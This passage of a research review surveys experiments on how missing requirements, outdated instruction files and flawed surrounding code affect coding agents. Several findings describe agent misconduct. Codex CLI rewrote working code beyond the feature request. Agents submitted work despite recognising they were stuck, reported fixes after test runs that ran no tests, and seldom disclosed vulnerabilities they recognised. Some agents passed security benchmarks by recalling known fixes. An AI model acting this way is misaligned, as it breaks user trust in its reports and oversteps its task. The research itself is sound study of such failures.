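Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, found a much larger effect. They removed one to three kinds of information from each SWE-bench task, and the success rate of an agent with a 36-billion-parameter model fell from 43.8% to 23.7% across 700 rewritten tasks. Information about the error, such as the error message, had the strongest association with success. Information about the expected behaviour had a weaker association, which seems to contradict Kim and colleagues' result.

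Much of the disagreement comes from differences in experimental design. Even the shortest bug reports in RealSWE described the observed failure, so RealSWE didn't test how agents perform without that description. The agent in *Asking What Matters* was also limited to 30 steps, compared with 100 in RealSWE, so it had less opportunity to work out the error itself. The ranking of the different kinds of information in *Asking What Matters* is uncertain anyway, because their confidence intervals overlap.

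When an agent builds new software, it has little existing code from which to infer what the user wants. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, tested this with 100 tasks based on freelance jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and a starter project. In one condition it could question a simulated client before it began coding, and in another it received the full requirements:

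| Model | Request only | After questioning the client | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

These are some of the largest effects of context in any experiment on coding agents, but they somewhat exaggerate how useless the software was without the client's answers. The missing information included how to start the program and what form its input and output should take, so software that met the client's needs could still fail the hidden tests. Even after questioning the client, the best of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, failed 33 of the 100 tasks. In a separate check of their understanding, the models gave wrong answers about 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained.

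### How often agents ask

SWE-Clar instructed agents to clarify the requirements before they started. In ordinary use, agents usually have to decide whether to ask, and several experiments have found that they often don't ask.

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) replaced the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with vague summaries. When the prompt required the agent to question a simulated user, all six models solved significantly more tasks than they did from the summary alone, with a relative gain of up to 74%. The researchers then mixed vague and complete tasks and invited the agent to ask if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions on 44% of the vague tasks, Claude Haiku 3.5 on 97%, and Qwen 3 Coder on all of them. A prompt that strongly encouraged questions reduced Sonnet 4's figure to 18% but had no effect on Qwen 3 Coder.

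Those models are now old, but newer ones also fail to ask most of the questions they need to. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 419 short programming problems, each with a list of key questions that the description left open. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 asked 15% of the key questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 32%. Of the questions GPT-5.5 did ask, 59% were on the list, so its main fault was asking too few. The models ran at a low reasoning setting, so the figures may understate what the models can do.

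In these experiments, most of the gaps were visible in the description. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), used gaps that an agent often discovers only after it has started work. Each of its 150 software tasks had three to five gaps, including missing values, ambiguous requests and contradictory requirements. Four leading models solved 67% to 85% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts when they had all the missing information, but 1% to 9% when they had to ask for it.

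The experiment's design partly explains this collapse. The researchers kept only tasks that agents could almost never solve without the answers, and an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. The models asked questions about 24% to 36% of the gaps. If an agent has a 35% chance of asking about each gap, independently of the others, it will ask about all four gaps in a typical task only 1.5% of the time (0.35⁴). At 80% per gap, it would ask about all four 41% of the time. Small increases in how often agents ask could therefore have a large effect on tasks with several gaps.

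An agent may notice a gap and still not ask about it. Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify the failed runs. In 45% of the Claude Opus 4.6 failures that the classifier attributed to poor alignment with the request, the agent had recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. A tool that helps agents detect missing information would not fix those failures.

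Each question an agent asks interrupts somebody, so CONTRA filters questions by checking whether the answer would change the program. It generates two plausible answers to a question, writes three programs for each answer, and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if the two groups of programs give consistently different results. With this method, GPT-5.5 asked 37% of the key questions instead of 15%, and half of the questions it asked were still key questions.

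Training can also improve the questions a model asks. *Asking What Matters* describes a small model trained to ask about information that affects success and that users can realistically supply. An agent given answers to this model's questions solved about as many tasks as one given answers to GPT-5's, though the small model asked an average of 3.0 questions per task and GPT-5 asked 5.1. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking about missing information and penalised it for irrelevant questions. It learned to ask better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database queries also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, so it had probably learned something more general than a list of topics to ask about.

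In all of these experiments, a language model played the user or released prepared answers. It replied immediately and often had the complete requirements. A real engineer may be busy or may never have made the decision the agent asks about, so these results probably overstate how much a team would gain from an agent that asks questions.

### Why many instructions files add so little

Withholding a fact can reduce the success rate to zero, yet adding a whole instructions file barely changed it in most trials. Coherence debt suggests that both can be true because text helps when it supplies a fact that the task needs and the agent cannot find or remember. General advice does not meet this condition because the model already knows it, and neither does a project overview, because the agent can list the folders itself. A bug report's description of the desired behaviour often does, because the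 user may be the only one who knows it.

Earlier results fit this explanation. In the ETH Zurich trial, more detailed task descriptions helped far more than instruction files did, and generated instruction files began to help once the project's other documentation was removed. The explanation does not cover every failure, though, since Khatri attributed his agents' near misses to a lack of skill.

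Explaining null results this way is risky because one can always say afterwards that the agent must have known the facts already. A fair test has to predict success from the facts an agent lacks. Mohammadi and colleagues tried a test close to this on real projects, and it failed.

The researchers ran four combinations of model and harness on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Since they could not observe which facts an agent had, they used a substitute based on imports, the lines in which one file loads code from another. For each edit, they identified the files linked to the edited file by imports and calculated the share that the agent had not recently read. Across 122 runs with usable records, this score predicted success no better than chance. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, was about 0.49, while chance would give 0.5.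 An earlier version of the score had an AUC above 0.92, but it included information that depended on the outcome, and the effect disappeared when the researchers removed that information.

They offer two possible reasons for the failure. The models may have memorised much of these popular projects, so they did not need to read the linked files, and imports may be a poor guide to the facts an edit needs. Their constructed tasks support the second reason. In those tasks, import links covered only 40% of the true dependencies, and 60% of the import links were irrelevant. Agents also opened the files more often when the facts were missing, so a measure based on reading can improve as the agent's information gets worse.

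The failure is therefore stronger evidence against the score than against the idea of coherence debt, but the idea still has no direct support from ordinary projects. The experiments on vague requests come closest to providing that support because they remove known information from real tasks. But that information is mostly about the problem and what the user wants, whereas an instructions file mainly describes how a project works. To test an instructions file the same way, researchers would have to identify the lines that an agent could neither find elsewhere nor remember, delete them one at a time, and run tasks that depend on them.

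## Experiments with outdated or wrong instructions

An agent can sometimes notice that a fact is missing, but a false instruction leaves no such gap. Three groups of researchers gave agents written instructions that the project's code contradicted. The agents usually followed a false instruction when it applied to their task. The consequences ranged from wasting a few steps to breaking code that had worked.

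### Conventions that contradict the code

Xu and Wu wrote 40 small Python projects. Each had three to eight modules, tests that the existing code passed, an instructions file and a request for a new feature. To build the feature, an agent had to make four or five choices between two conventions. Across the projects, there were 16 kinds of choice, such as how to report messages, store money or signal errors. For each choice, the existing code used one convention throughout, and the instructions file required the other. The feature requests did not mention conventions.

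An agent might seem to follow the file when it is only doing what it usually does. To rule this out, the researchers reversed each kind of conflict in about half of the projects that contained it. For instance, some files required `print` where the code used `logging`, and others did the reverse.

They ran Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol twice on each project, with and without an extra sentence in the user-level file. The sentence told the agent that when documentation and code disagree, it should "follow the conventions used in the existing code" and report each inconsistency in its final reply. This made 320 runs, with 720 choices in each condition:

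| Result | Claude Code, no sentence | Claude Code, with sentence | Codex CLI, no sentence | Codex CLI, with sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

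Without the sentence, 90.1% of all choices matched the outdated file, 4.2% matched the code and the rest matched neither. Both agents usually followed the file in 14 of the 16 kinds of choice. The exceptions were money and configuration, where Claude Code followed the file less than half the time. Claude Code may have had a practical reason to match the code on money, because new code that stores amounts in a different form from the old code can produce wrong totals when the two are used together.

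In one task, the instructions file contained an instruction to report messages with `print`, which displays text on the screen. The existing modules used `logging`, Python's standard system for recording messages, which can write them to a file. Claude Code wrote the new feature with `print` and mentioned the mismatch in its final reply. The feature worked, but a developer searching the project's log file would not find its messages. With the extra sentence, Claude Code used `logging` and listed the conflicts it had found.

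Claude Code had already found the contradiction, so more searching would not have helped. In one reply it wrote that four existing modules "still use logging, pathlib, str.format() and absolute imports, which go against CLAUDE.md". It had concluded that the code, rather than CLAUDE.md, needed to change. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of how assistants handle outdated memories of their users, describes a similar problem in which a model recognises that a memory is outdated but may not act on the updated fact.

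A developer who reads Claude Code's reports at least has a chance to catch the problem. Codex CLI gave almost no warning, and in 60 of its 80 runs without the sentence, it followed the file without mentioning the conflict. When a value was missing altogether, Claude Opus always reported the gap, while GPT-5 in Codex CLI never did. Nobody gave these tasks to programmers, so it is unknown whether they would have questioned the file more often.

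### Rewrites of working code

In the other 20 runs, Codex CLI changed the existing code to match the file, although the request was only for a new feature. These runs removed a median of 198 lines from nine existing files. They were spread over 12 of the 40 projects, so the cause was not one badly designed task.

One of the projects, kanbanlite, had an enumeration named `Column`, a fixed set of named values that lets a program reject any other value. AGENTS.md required plain text constants instead, so Codex CLI replaced the enumeration with them. The project's original tests could then no longer import `Column`. Xu and Wu found that the original tests failed in 17 of the 20 runs with rewrites.

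These 17 runs account for every test failure in the experiment. In its 80 runs without the sentence, Claude Code passed all the tests but followed the outdated file in 86.4% of its choices. Success rates alone would therefore not reveal any harm from the false files.

In these rewrites, a single session could spread a false convention through nine files that nobody had asked the agent to touch. The earlier formula for uncaught errors leaves this out because it counts only one wrong edit per session.

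### A wrong standard compared with no standard

A few months before Xu and Wu's study, Mohammadi and colleagues tested what agents do without the false instruction, which Xu and Wu did not test. Their experiment covered ten conventions, each with one form they considered better practice. For example, good code stores money in whole cents, because floating-point numbers can introduce rounding errors, and it records times with their time zone.

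A written standard in a file named STYLE.md set out the rules, and the project's existing modules provided examples. The agent received 12 small tasks, one at a time, and made up to ten of these choices in each. The existing code demonstrated the better form in all three conditions, and only the standard changed:

| Written standard | Choices scored | Share in the better form |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the code | 1,125 | 100% |
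| None | 1,065 | 33% |
| Required the worse form | 1,195 | 0% |

A script classified each choice from the text of the new code and counted it only if exactly one of the two forms was present. The script did not run the code, so the percentages measure whether agents adopted the better practices, not whether their programs worked. Each condition had ten trials, and every trial with a standard scored either 100% or 0%.

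This experiment supports both halves of the amplification claim more clearly than any other. On the same tasks, agents wrote uniformly good code when given a correct standard and uniformly poor code when given a wrong one. The effect is much larger than in any trial of ordinary instruction files, partly because the researchers designed each task to require the choices that the standard covered. Most lines in an ordinary file are irrelevant to the task, and hidden tests would not detect many of the differences in the code.

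The middle result is the most surprising of the three. Agents without a standard used the better form only a third of the time, even though they could see it in the existing modules. They may not have read enough of the modules, or they may have defaulted to the form they usually write. The result complicates the common advice to leave out of an instructions file anything that an agent can work out from the code, because an agent that can infer a convention from examples won't necessarily do so.

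In a separate set of 39 trials, Mohammadi and colleagues varied how many of the ten rules the existing code contradicted and whether the written standard or the code showed better practice. Agents on two different harnesses followed the written standard on every contested choice. They wrote bad code when the standard required it, even though the existing code showed good practice, so they were not just writing what they considered sensible. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but with no exceptions in 39 trials, the result is unlikely to be due to how they analyzed the data.

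### Whether the instruction hierarchy is the cause

Xu and Wu attribute their result to the instruction hierarchy, in which the user message containing the file outranks the tool output containing the code. They therefore predict that agents will follow an outdated file even after noticing that it conflicts with the code, and that an instruction giving the code precedence will reverse the outcome.

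Both predictions held. Claude Code noticed nearly every conflict and still followed the file. The extra sentence raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%, an increase of 87 percentage points (95% range 84 to 91). The strong wording that Claude Code places around instruction files cannot be the main reason it followed them, because Codex CLI adds no such wording and followed the files even more closely.

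Other explanations, however, make the same predictions. An agent might take the file as what the team wants and the code as not yet updated to match. A programmer new to the project could reasonably think the same. Claude Code's remark that some modules "still use" the old conventions fits this reading well. If so, a sentence stating that the code takes precedence would correct the misunderstanding, and the type of message in which each source arrived would not matter.

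Models might also trust plain English more than code, regardless of where the English comes from. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models, all now old, to predict the output of short programs. Adding misleading comments lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average. The comments and the code arrived in the same message, so the instruction hierarchy cannot explain the effect. Models that reasoned at length before answering resisted most of these distractions better, which suggests that the effect is weaker in current agents.

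Newer models can recognise when documentation is wrong. In *Measuring LLM Trust Allocation Across Conflicting Software Artifacts*, Ulfat, Sabit and Hossain (2026) gave seven models Java methods and their documentation, with an error planted in one or the other, and told the models not to favour either source. Each model detected between 67% and 94% of the errors in the documentation. Detection rates for errors in the code were 21 to 43 percentage points lower. This pattern is unlikely if models generally prefer English over code. However, the models only had to judge the sources, while an agent writing code must also decide which one to follow.

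The standard in the experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the hierarchy. Harnesses do not normally load a file named STYLE.md, so the agents presumably opened it with a tool, as they did the code. Both sources would then have had the same low rank, yet the agents followed the standard over the code every time. However, the tasks included an instruction to reread the standard, which may have given it the authority of the user's request. The researchers say their results do not separate the effect of authority from those of prose or reading order.

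Huang and colleagues found that agents favour rules in project files over rules in tool descriptions, which fits the hierarchy. But a tool description explains how to use a tool, and they did not test what a tool returns. A more decisive experiment would put the same false line in the instructions file in some runs and in a document that the agent opens without being told to in others. The researchers could also paste the contradicting code into the user's message. If the hierarchy is the cause, the false line should have less influence when it arrives as tool output, and the code should have more influence when it comes from the user.

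If the ranking is the cause, outdated files could do more harm as developers train models to resist prompt injection more strongly. If agents are instead guessing which source a team prefers, the team could solve much of the problem by wording its file more clearly.

### When the corrective sentence would be wrong

Xu and Wu decided that the file in their experiment was outdated, but the same file and code could belong to a team that had just adopted a new convention and had not yet converted its old modules. When a project prints its messages and its file requires `logging`, neither the code nor the file shows which came first. The 91.4% figure therefore measures how well agents follow the file's instruction, not how well they identify which source is right.

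Suppose the web shop's developers decide to move to `Decimal` and begin by changing the line on prices in AGENTS.md. They then convert the modules one at a time over several months, so for most of that period the file is right but most of the code is out of date. An agent with the extra sentence would keep adding code that stores prices in cents, and the developers would have to convert that too.

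Rules for new code cause a similar problem. The shop's file requires type annotations on every public function, but some of its older functions may have none. An agent could treat this as a disagreement between documentation and code and leave the annotations out. Xu and Wu expect other lines in the file, such as build commands, to keep their effect, but their experiment did not measure this. Their projects also followed each convention consistently. The sentence does not specify which form to copy when half of a project's modules use one and half use the other.

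The mistake may also be in the code. The sentence offers some protection in that case because it requires the agent to report each inconsistency. Both agents reported conflicts in all 160 runs that included the sentence. But those conflicts were easy to see, and Ulfat and colleagues found that models miss many more problems when the fault is in the code.

These cases are a reason to be cautious about Xu and Wu's proposal that harness makers put the rule in the system prompt. A developer who adds the rule knows it is there and can remove it during a migration, but a rule in the system prompt would apply to every team, including those whose files are ahead of their code. Asking the agent to report inconsistencies is much less risky than ordering it to follow the code, but the researchers tested the two only together. A team midway through a migration could also remove the ambiguity with a line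 such as "New code uses `Decimal`; older modules still use cents."

### Three outdated lines from real projects

Conflicts that researchers construct may differ from those that arise as a project changes. Since outdated references are common in public repositories, Mehtiyev and colleagues looked for real ones. A script extracted the file and folder names that instruction files mention and flagged those that no longer existed. The researchers then kept only lines that told the agent to do something, that had been correct until a recorded change, and that belonged to an active project with working tests. Three lines qualified:

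- pyflow, a tool for analysing Python programs, gave a command for running one group of tests. The tests had moved to another folder in July 2026.
- cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models, named the file that defined a particular interface. The interface had moved to a different file.
- aghub, a project written in Rust, listed the steps for adding support for a new agent. The folder in the first step had moved to a separate package.

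Developers had edited these instruction files 2, 13 and 4 times after the moves without correcting the lines. Developers can evidently edit a file regularly without rereading all of it.

For each project, the researchers introduced small bugs that its tests could detect, 22 in all. Claude Code then tried to fix each bug with the outdated line in place, with the line corrected and with it deleted. They used two models, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and repeated each combination five to seven times, for a total of 732 runs. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent used the old path:

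| Line | Left in place | Deleted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command (pyflow) | 78 of 80 | 1 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Code location (cog) | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |
| Procedure (aghub) | 55 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

Whether agents followed a line in the instructions depended mostly on the task. Every fix in pyflow ended with a test run, so agents nearly always tried the documented command. No task in cog required the file that the line named, and agents ignored the line even when working in the same package.

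In aghub, how often agents used the old folder depended on the wording of the bug report. When the report described the problem in general terms, agents used the old folder in 39 of 40 runs. When it named the faulty function, Haiku used the folder in 4 of 20 runs and Sonnet in 12 of 20, even though the report also gave the function's correct location. A second instructions file in the project also gave the new location, but this did not prevent the error. In McMillan's experiment, a mild contradiction between two files likewise had no measurable effect on what agents did.

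A precise task description can thus make a false line in the instructions file less harmful, though not reliably. Agents mentioned the file before first using an old path in only 2 of 133 runs, so a developer reading the session record would have had trouble tracing the error to that file.

### A test run that tested nothing

The old paths had almost no effect on whether the agents succeeded. They fixed the bug in 242 of 244 runs with the outdated line, 240 with the corrected line and 242 with the line deleted. In four of the pyflow tasks, Sonnet produced exactly the same change in all 15 runs, whichever version of the line it had.

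The version of the line did affect how the agents checked their work. In one pyflow task, Sonnet found and fixed the bug in the same three steps with every version. With the outdated version, it then ran a test command that pointed to a folder that no longer existed, so no tests ran. The testing program exited with an error, but Sonnet had passed its output through `tail`, which displays only the last few lines. When commands are chained this way, the system normally reports only whether the last one worked. `tail` had worked, so the harness recorded a success.

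In 64 of the 80 pyflow runs with the outdated command, at least one call to the old path ran no tests, and Claude Code did not mark any of those calls as errors. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check after the fix tested nothing. This never happened with the corrected command.

Agents later ran real tests in 76 of the 78 runs that used the old path, usually within a couple of steps. The printed output showed that the folder was missing, unless the agent had also hidden that, as Haiku did in 16 runs. But an agent that stopped after the empty check would have reported an untested fix. With small bugs like these, the fix was usually right anyway. On harder work, a check that tests nothing could let a wrong fix through.

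The measurable extra effort was small. Sonnet made about a third more tool calls per pyflow task with the outdated command (7.8) than with the corrected one (5.8). This difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, and the researchers detected no extra effort in the other cases. Mehtiyev and colleagues note that the total extra effort also depends on how often tasks involve the outdated instruction, which they did not measure.

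Whether the agent told the developer about the outdated command depended on when it ran into the problem. When the bug report named the faulty function, Sonnet mentioned the missing folder in its final reply in 17 of 20 runs. In most of those runs, it had run into the problem while checking its fix. With a vague report, it ran into the problem earlier, while reproducing the bug, and did not mention the folder in any of the 20 runs. Haiku pointed out other outdated parts of the instructions file in its final reply in 22 of its 120 aghub runs, and often explained that it had left them alone because they were not part of the bug.

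No agent edited the file, and none of the replies suggested correcting the outdated line. The line therefore stayed in place, where it could mislead the agent in the next session, as the repetition reading predicts.

### Why a false convention does more lasting harm than a false path

The two studies of outdated files seem to disagree about how much harm such files do. Much of the difference arises because an agent finds out early that a path is wrong but usually gets no such warning about a wrong convention. For example, `print` works in any Python program, even if the team prefers something else, and the project's tests will usually pass.

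Once an agent finds the right file, a false file path in its instructions has no effect on the finished change. The path causes about the same amount of extra work in each session where an agent follows it. A false convention, however, becomes part of the project's code, where later agents and programmers may copy it, so the extra work it causes can grow until somebody cleans up the code.

An agent could detect a false convention by comparing the file with the code, but agents seem not to do this routinely unless something prompts them. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026), a study of how coding agents find, read and write documentation, reports no case of an agent checking the documentation against the code. Claude Code did notice the conflicts in Xu and Wu's projects, where almost every choice in the new feature involved one.

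A program can also check paths more easily than conventions. A script can find missing paths without knowing whether the instructions file or the code is right, although a missing path is not always a mistake, since an instruction may name a file that the agent is supposed to create. To check a convention, somebody has to decide whether the file or the code reflects what the team now wants. Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest that a harness could look for missing paths when it loads an instructions file, and that agents should treat a test run without any tests as a failure. They have not tried either measure.

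### Correcting a line or deleting it

Correcting an outdated line worked better than deleting it in both experiments that compared the two. In the pyflow and aghub runs, no agent used the old path after the line was corrected, but agents still used it in 21 of 160 runs after the line was deleted. Twenty of those 21 runs were in aghub, where agents guessed the old folder from the way the code was organised. In the experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues, the better form made up 0% of choices with the false standard, 33% with no standard and 100% with the correct one.

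Deleting a wrong line instead of correcting it also loses the help that the correct version would have given. Without any test command, Sonnet needed 7.8 tool calls per pyflow task, as many as with the outdated command, because it had to work out how to run the tests. For conventions, however, the wrong standard was clearly worse than none, because it kept agents from following the one-third of examples that they would otherwise have followed.

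How much deletion helps depends on whether the agent has another source for the right answer and uses it. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), researchers corrected a false fact in an agent's memory but left a conclusion that the agent had drawn from it. The agent then answered 90.7% of 462 questions correctly. When they removed the outdated conclusion, accuracy rose to 99.6%. The agent could draw the right conclusion from the corrected fact, which was already in its memory. When engineers delete a line about conventions, the agent has to find the answer in the code, and agents without a standard did so only a third of the time.

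Correcting an outdated line takes more knowledge than deleting it, because the developer must know what is now true, not just that the line is false. The sentence Xu and Wu propose requires neither kind of knowledge, since it works on outdated lines that nobody has found yet. However, it overrides every line that disagrees with the code, including lines that are right. Its most useful product may be the list of inconsistencies in the agent's reply, which developers can use to find lines to check and correct.

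## Experiments on flawed surrounding code and on security instructions

Agents tend to follow a written rule over code that contradicts it, but many decisions in a project have no written rule. For those, the agent relies mainly on the existing code, which contains unwritten assumptions. Suppose the web shop's invoice page opens any file a visitor names, even one that is not an invoice. An agent that models a new receipts page on this page may repeat the flaw.

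### Early experiments with code completion

Researchers noticed this kind of problem before coding agents existed. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues tested Codex, an early OpenAI model that could only continue the text it received. Today's Codex agent has the same name. They gave the model 158 short programming problems, each preceded by three other problems with solutions. The solutions were all correct in some prompts, and in others each had a subtle bug, such as a count that was off by one.

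Codex wrote worse code when the prompt contained buggy solutions, and the gap was wider for larger models. Telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that larger models still wrote more correct code overall, but they gained less from their size when the prompt contained bugs. This is probably because Codex learned to predict what comes next in public code, where buggy code tends to follow other buggy code. Chen, Tworek and colleagues expected the problem to persist or get worse as models grew.

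Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, put the flaw in the program that the model had to finish. They defined a potential bug as a small edit to the first part of a program that makes a previously correct ending fail. In one of their examples, a function that tracks a bank balance subtracts each deposit instead of adding it. They made 1,896 such cases by reversing operators in correct solutions. They also built a second set from programming contests, pairing a rejected program with the same person's accepted one. The table gives the share of attempts by CodeGen-2B, a model with two billion parameters, that passed all the tests:

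| First part of the program | Reversed operators | Contest mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 54.9% | 37.8% |
| Removed | 9.3% | 8.6% |
| Contains a potential bug | 3.1% | 4.3% |

The model did worse with a flawed beginning than with almost no beginning, so bad context can be worse than none. However, the model could only add code after the faulty line, while a coding agent can go back and change it. When a second model first rewrote the most suspicious line, CodeGen-2B's result on the reversed operators rose to 24.9%, still less than half its result with correct code.

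*LLMs are Bug Replicators (2025)* tested seven somewhat newer models, including GPT-4o, on code where developers had previously made mistakes. Of the bugs the models wrote, 44.44% were identical to the developers' bugs. Some of these may have come from training data rather than from the surrounding code. All the models in these early experiments have long been superseded, and none worked as an agent that could search a project or run its tests.

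### Vulnerabilities that current agents copy

In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested current agents on 20 known memory-safety vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can exploit. The vulnerabilities came from five widely used C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg. For each one, the researchers removed the code around it and asked an agent to rewrite that code from a short description that did not mention the risk.

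Each project also contained similar code elsewhere. The researchers prepared two versions of each project for the same task, one in which most or all of this similar code was secure and one in which it was not. In a task from OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards, the agent had to write code that builds a file path. A neighbouring file did nearly the same job, but only in the secure version did it first check that the path would fit in the memory reserved for it. GPT-5.6 Sol read the neighbouring file in both versions but included the check in its own code only when that file had it.

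An attempt counted as secure if the project compiled and did not crash on an input known to trigger the original flaw. Across 100 attempts per version, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code 91% of the time when the similar code was secure and 42% when it was insecure. The gap averaged 35.4 percentage points across the five models and was at least 25 for each. The five included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the problem has not disappeared with better models.

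These figures come from tasks chosen because the project contained a close match for the vulnerable code, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary edit would copy a flaw. The gap between the two versions also combines the harm from a bad example with the help from a good one. Sun and colleagues had no neutral version to compare with, because the tasks cannot exist without the surrounding project.

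A second experiment included a neutral version. Three agents built small web applications in 96 tasks, either alone or in a folder with up to five finished applications that the new one did not depend on. Insecure applications in the folder lowered the share of new applications that were both correct and secure by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. When the prompt told the agents to follow the existing style, both effects were larger with five finished applications than with one.

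Both parts of the amplification claim therefore hold here, but the effect is far smaller than in the C and C++ projects. Agents in those projects had to read the surrounding code to do the task, whereas agents here did not have to read the neighbouring applications. This may also explain why agents in the experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues, working without a written standard, followed good examples in the existing code only a third of the time. Code seems to influence an agent most when it closely resembles what the agent has to write and the agent has to read it to do the task.

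### Whether the effect has shrunk

Flawed code unrelated to the task appears to affect current agents less than it affected Codex. Codex did worse after buggy solutions to unrelated problems, as if any poor code could lower the quality of its output. Sun and colleagues ran a similar test by surrounding the new application with neighbours whose vulnerabilities could not occur in it. Security changed only slightly, and in different directions for different agents, even when the prompt told the agents to follow the neighbours' style. When neighbours did make an application less secure, the new flaws were mostly of the same type as the neighbours' flaws. Current agents seem to copy particular patterns rather than write worse code in general.

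Models still have a strong tendency to copy relevant flaws. The experiments don't show whether this tendency has weakened since 2021 or 2023, because the early ones measured ordinary bugs and the recent one measured vulnerabilities. Relevance also matters when a team decides what to clean up first, because a flaw in a file that serves as the usual pattern for new features is more likely to spread than an old one in code that nobody will imitate.

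Sun and colleagues also warn of a cycle in which each vulnerability an agent copies becomes an example for the next agent. False conventions can spread in the same way. The cycle is a reasonable extrapolation, but they measured only a single step of it. Whether it develops depends on how many flaws a team finds and fixes between changes.

### Agents that recognise a flaw after writing it

The agents usually had the information needed to avoid the vulnerabilities. After three of the agents had written insecure code, Sun and colleagues asked each one, in the same conversation, whether its implementation contained any bugs. On average, the agents identified the specific vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. When asked instead why they had written the code that way, the agents cited similarly flawed code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of their answers. A model's explanation of its own behaviour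 can be wrong, but this one is consistent with the experiment, in which changing the similar code changed the result.

Without such a question, the agents rarely warned anyone. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the vulnerability in its final reply in 11.8% of the insecure cases and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%. The other three models never did. In Xu and Wu's experiment, Claude Code had warned about outdated instructions much more often, probably because an agent can notice that a false instruction conflicts with the code, whereas a copied flaw matches the code around it.

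This supports part of the lost interception reading, because the reviewer receives insecure code with no warning, though again there were no programmers to compare with. The results also suggest that asking the agent to review its work before it finishes could be an easy remedy. Sun and colleagues recommend this, but they did not test whether agents would fix the flaws they found or how many false alarms they would raise about secure code.

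### Instructions about how to use existing code

The researchers also added a sentence to the task to see whether it would stop the copying. The table shows the gap in the C and C++ projects between secure and insecure surroundings:

| Added sentence | Gap across the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 points |
| Follow the project's structure and code style | 39 to 55 points |
| Be careful not to bring in bugs from existing code, or follow security best practices | 11 to 32 points |

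Telling an agent to match the existing style is common advice, but in these projects it made the agents copy more vulnerabilities. Xu and Wu propose adding a sentence to outdated instructions files that tells the agent to follow the conventions in the code. This might have the same side effect, though neither group tested it. Following a logging convention is different from copying a missing safety check, but the agent has to tell the two apart itself.

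In the web application tasks, the warning against copying bugs reduced both the harm from insecure surrounding code and the benefit from secure surrounding code, compared with the instruction to match that code's style. The agents apparently relied less on existing code of either kind, and the warning did not make them more selective.

The general security reminder did better in one respect, since it also made web applications more secure when there was no neighbouring code. But it did not cancel the influence of bad examples. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in every attempt when the similar C and C++ code was secure, but in only 68% of attempts when it was not.

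### How researchers test for security

A functional test checks that a program does what its users want, while an exploit test checks whether an attacker can make it do something else. For the shop's invoice page, a functional test would request an invoice and check that the page returns the right one. An exploit test would request a file outside the invoice folder and check that the page does not return it. A page that opens any requested file would pass the functional test but fail the exploit test.

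BaxBench, a 2025 benchmark, runs functional tests and security exploits against web applications that a model writes from a specification. It compares three prompts: one that does not mention security, one with a general reminder, and one that names the weaknesses the exploits target. BaxBench calls the last one an "oracle" because a real developer could seldom anticipate every weakness so exactly. Claude Opus 4.5 could evidently write more secure code than it did by default. According to Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, the published share of its applications that were both correct and secure rose from 56.1% without a reminder to 68.6% with the oracle.

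Nearly a third of the applications still failed one kind of test or the other. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025), which generates tests of this kind automatically, found that running the model as an agent in a harness improved the results slightly but left a clear security gap. Its exploits flagged more programs as insecure than those people had written for BaxBench. A manual check of all 71 exploits found only one that was unsound. An exploit test can prove that a program has a flaw but not that it has none, so success rates on these benchmarks probably overstate how secure the code is.

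The gap between working and secure code is wider on changes to large existing projects. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 186 features that programmers had once implemented with a vulnerability and later fixed. They removed each feature and had agents write it again. Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 57.0% of the features, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%. Because the researchers picked features that people had got wrong, these rates can't be compared with those of programmers in general.

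Newer agents may have improved more at writing working code than at writing secure code, judging by one commercial benchmark. In April 2026, Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* gave its highest security score to Cursor with GPT-5.5, which produced working code on 84.9% of tasks and secure code on 24.0%. Endor Labs sells security products, so it has an interest in the result, but it has also corrected scores downwards because some agents had passed security tests by recalling the real fix from memory (Compagna, 2026, *Recall, Not Reasoning*).

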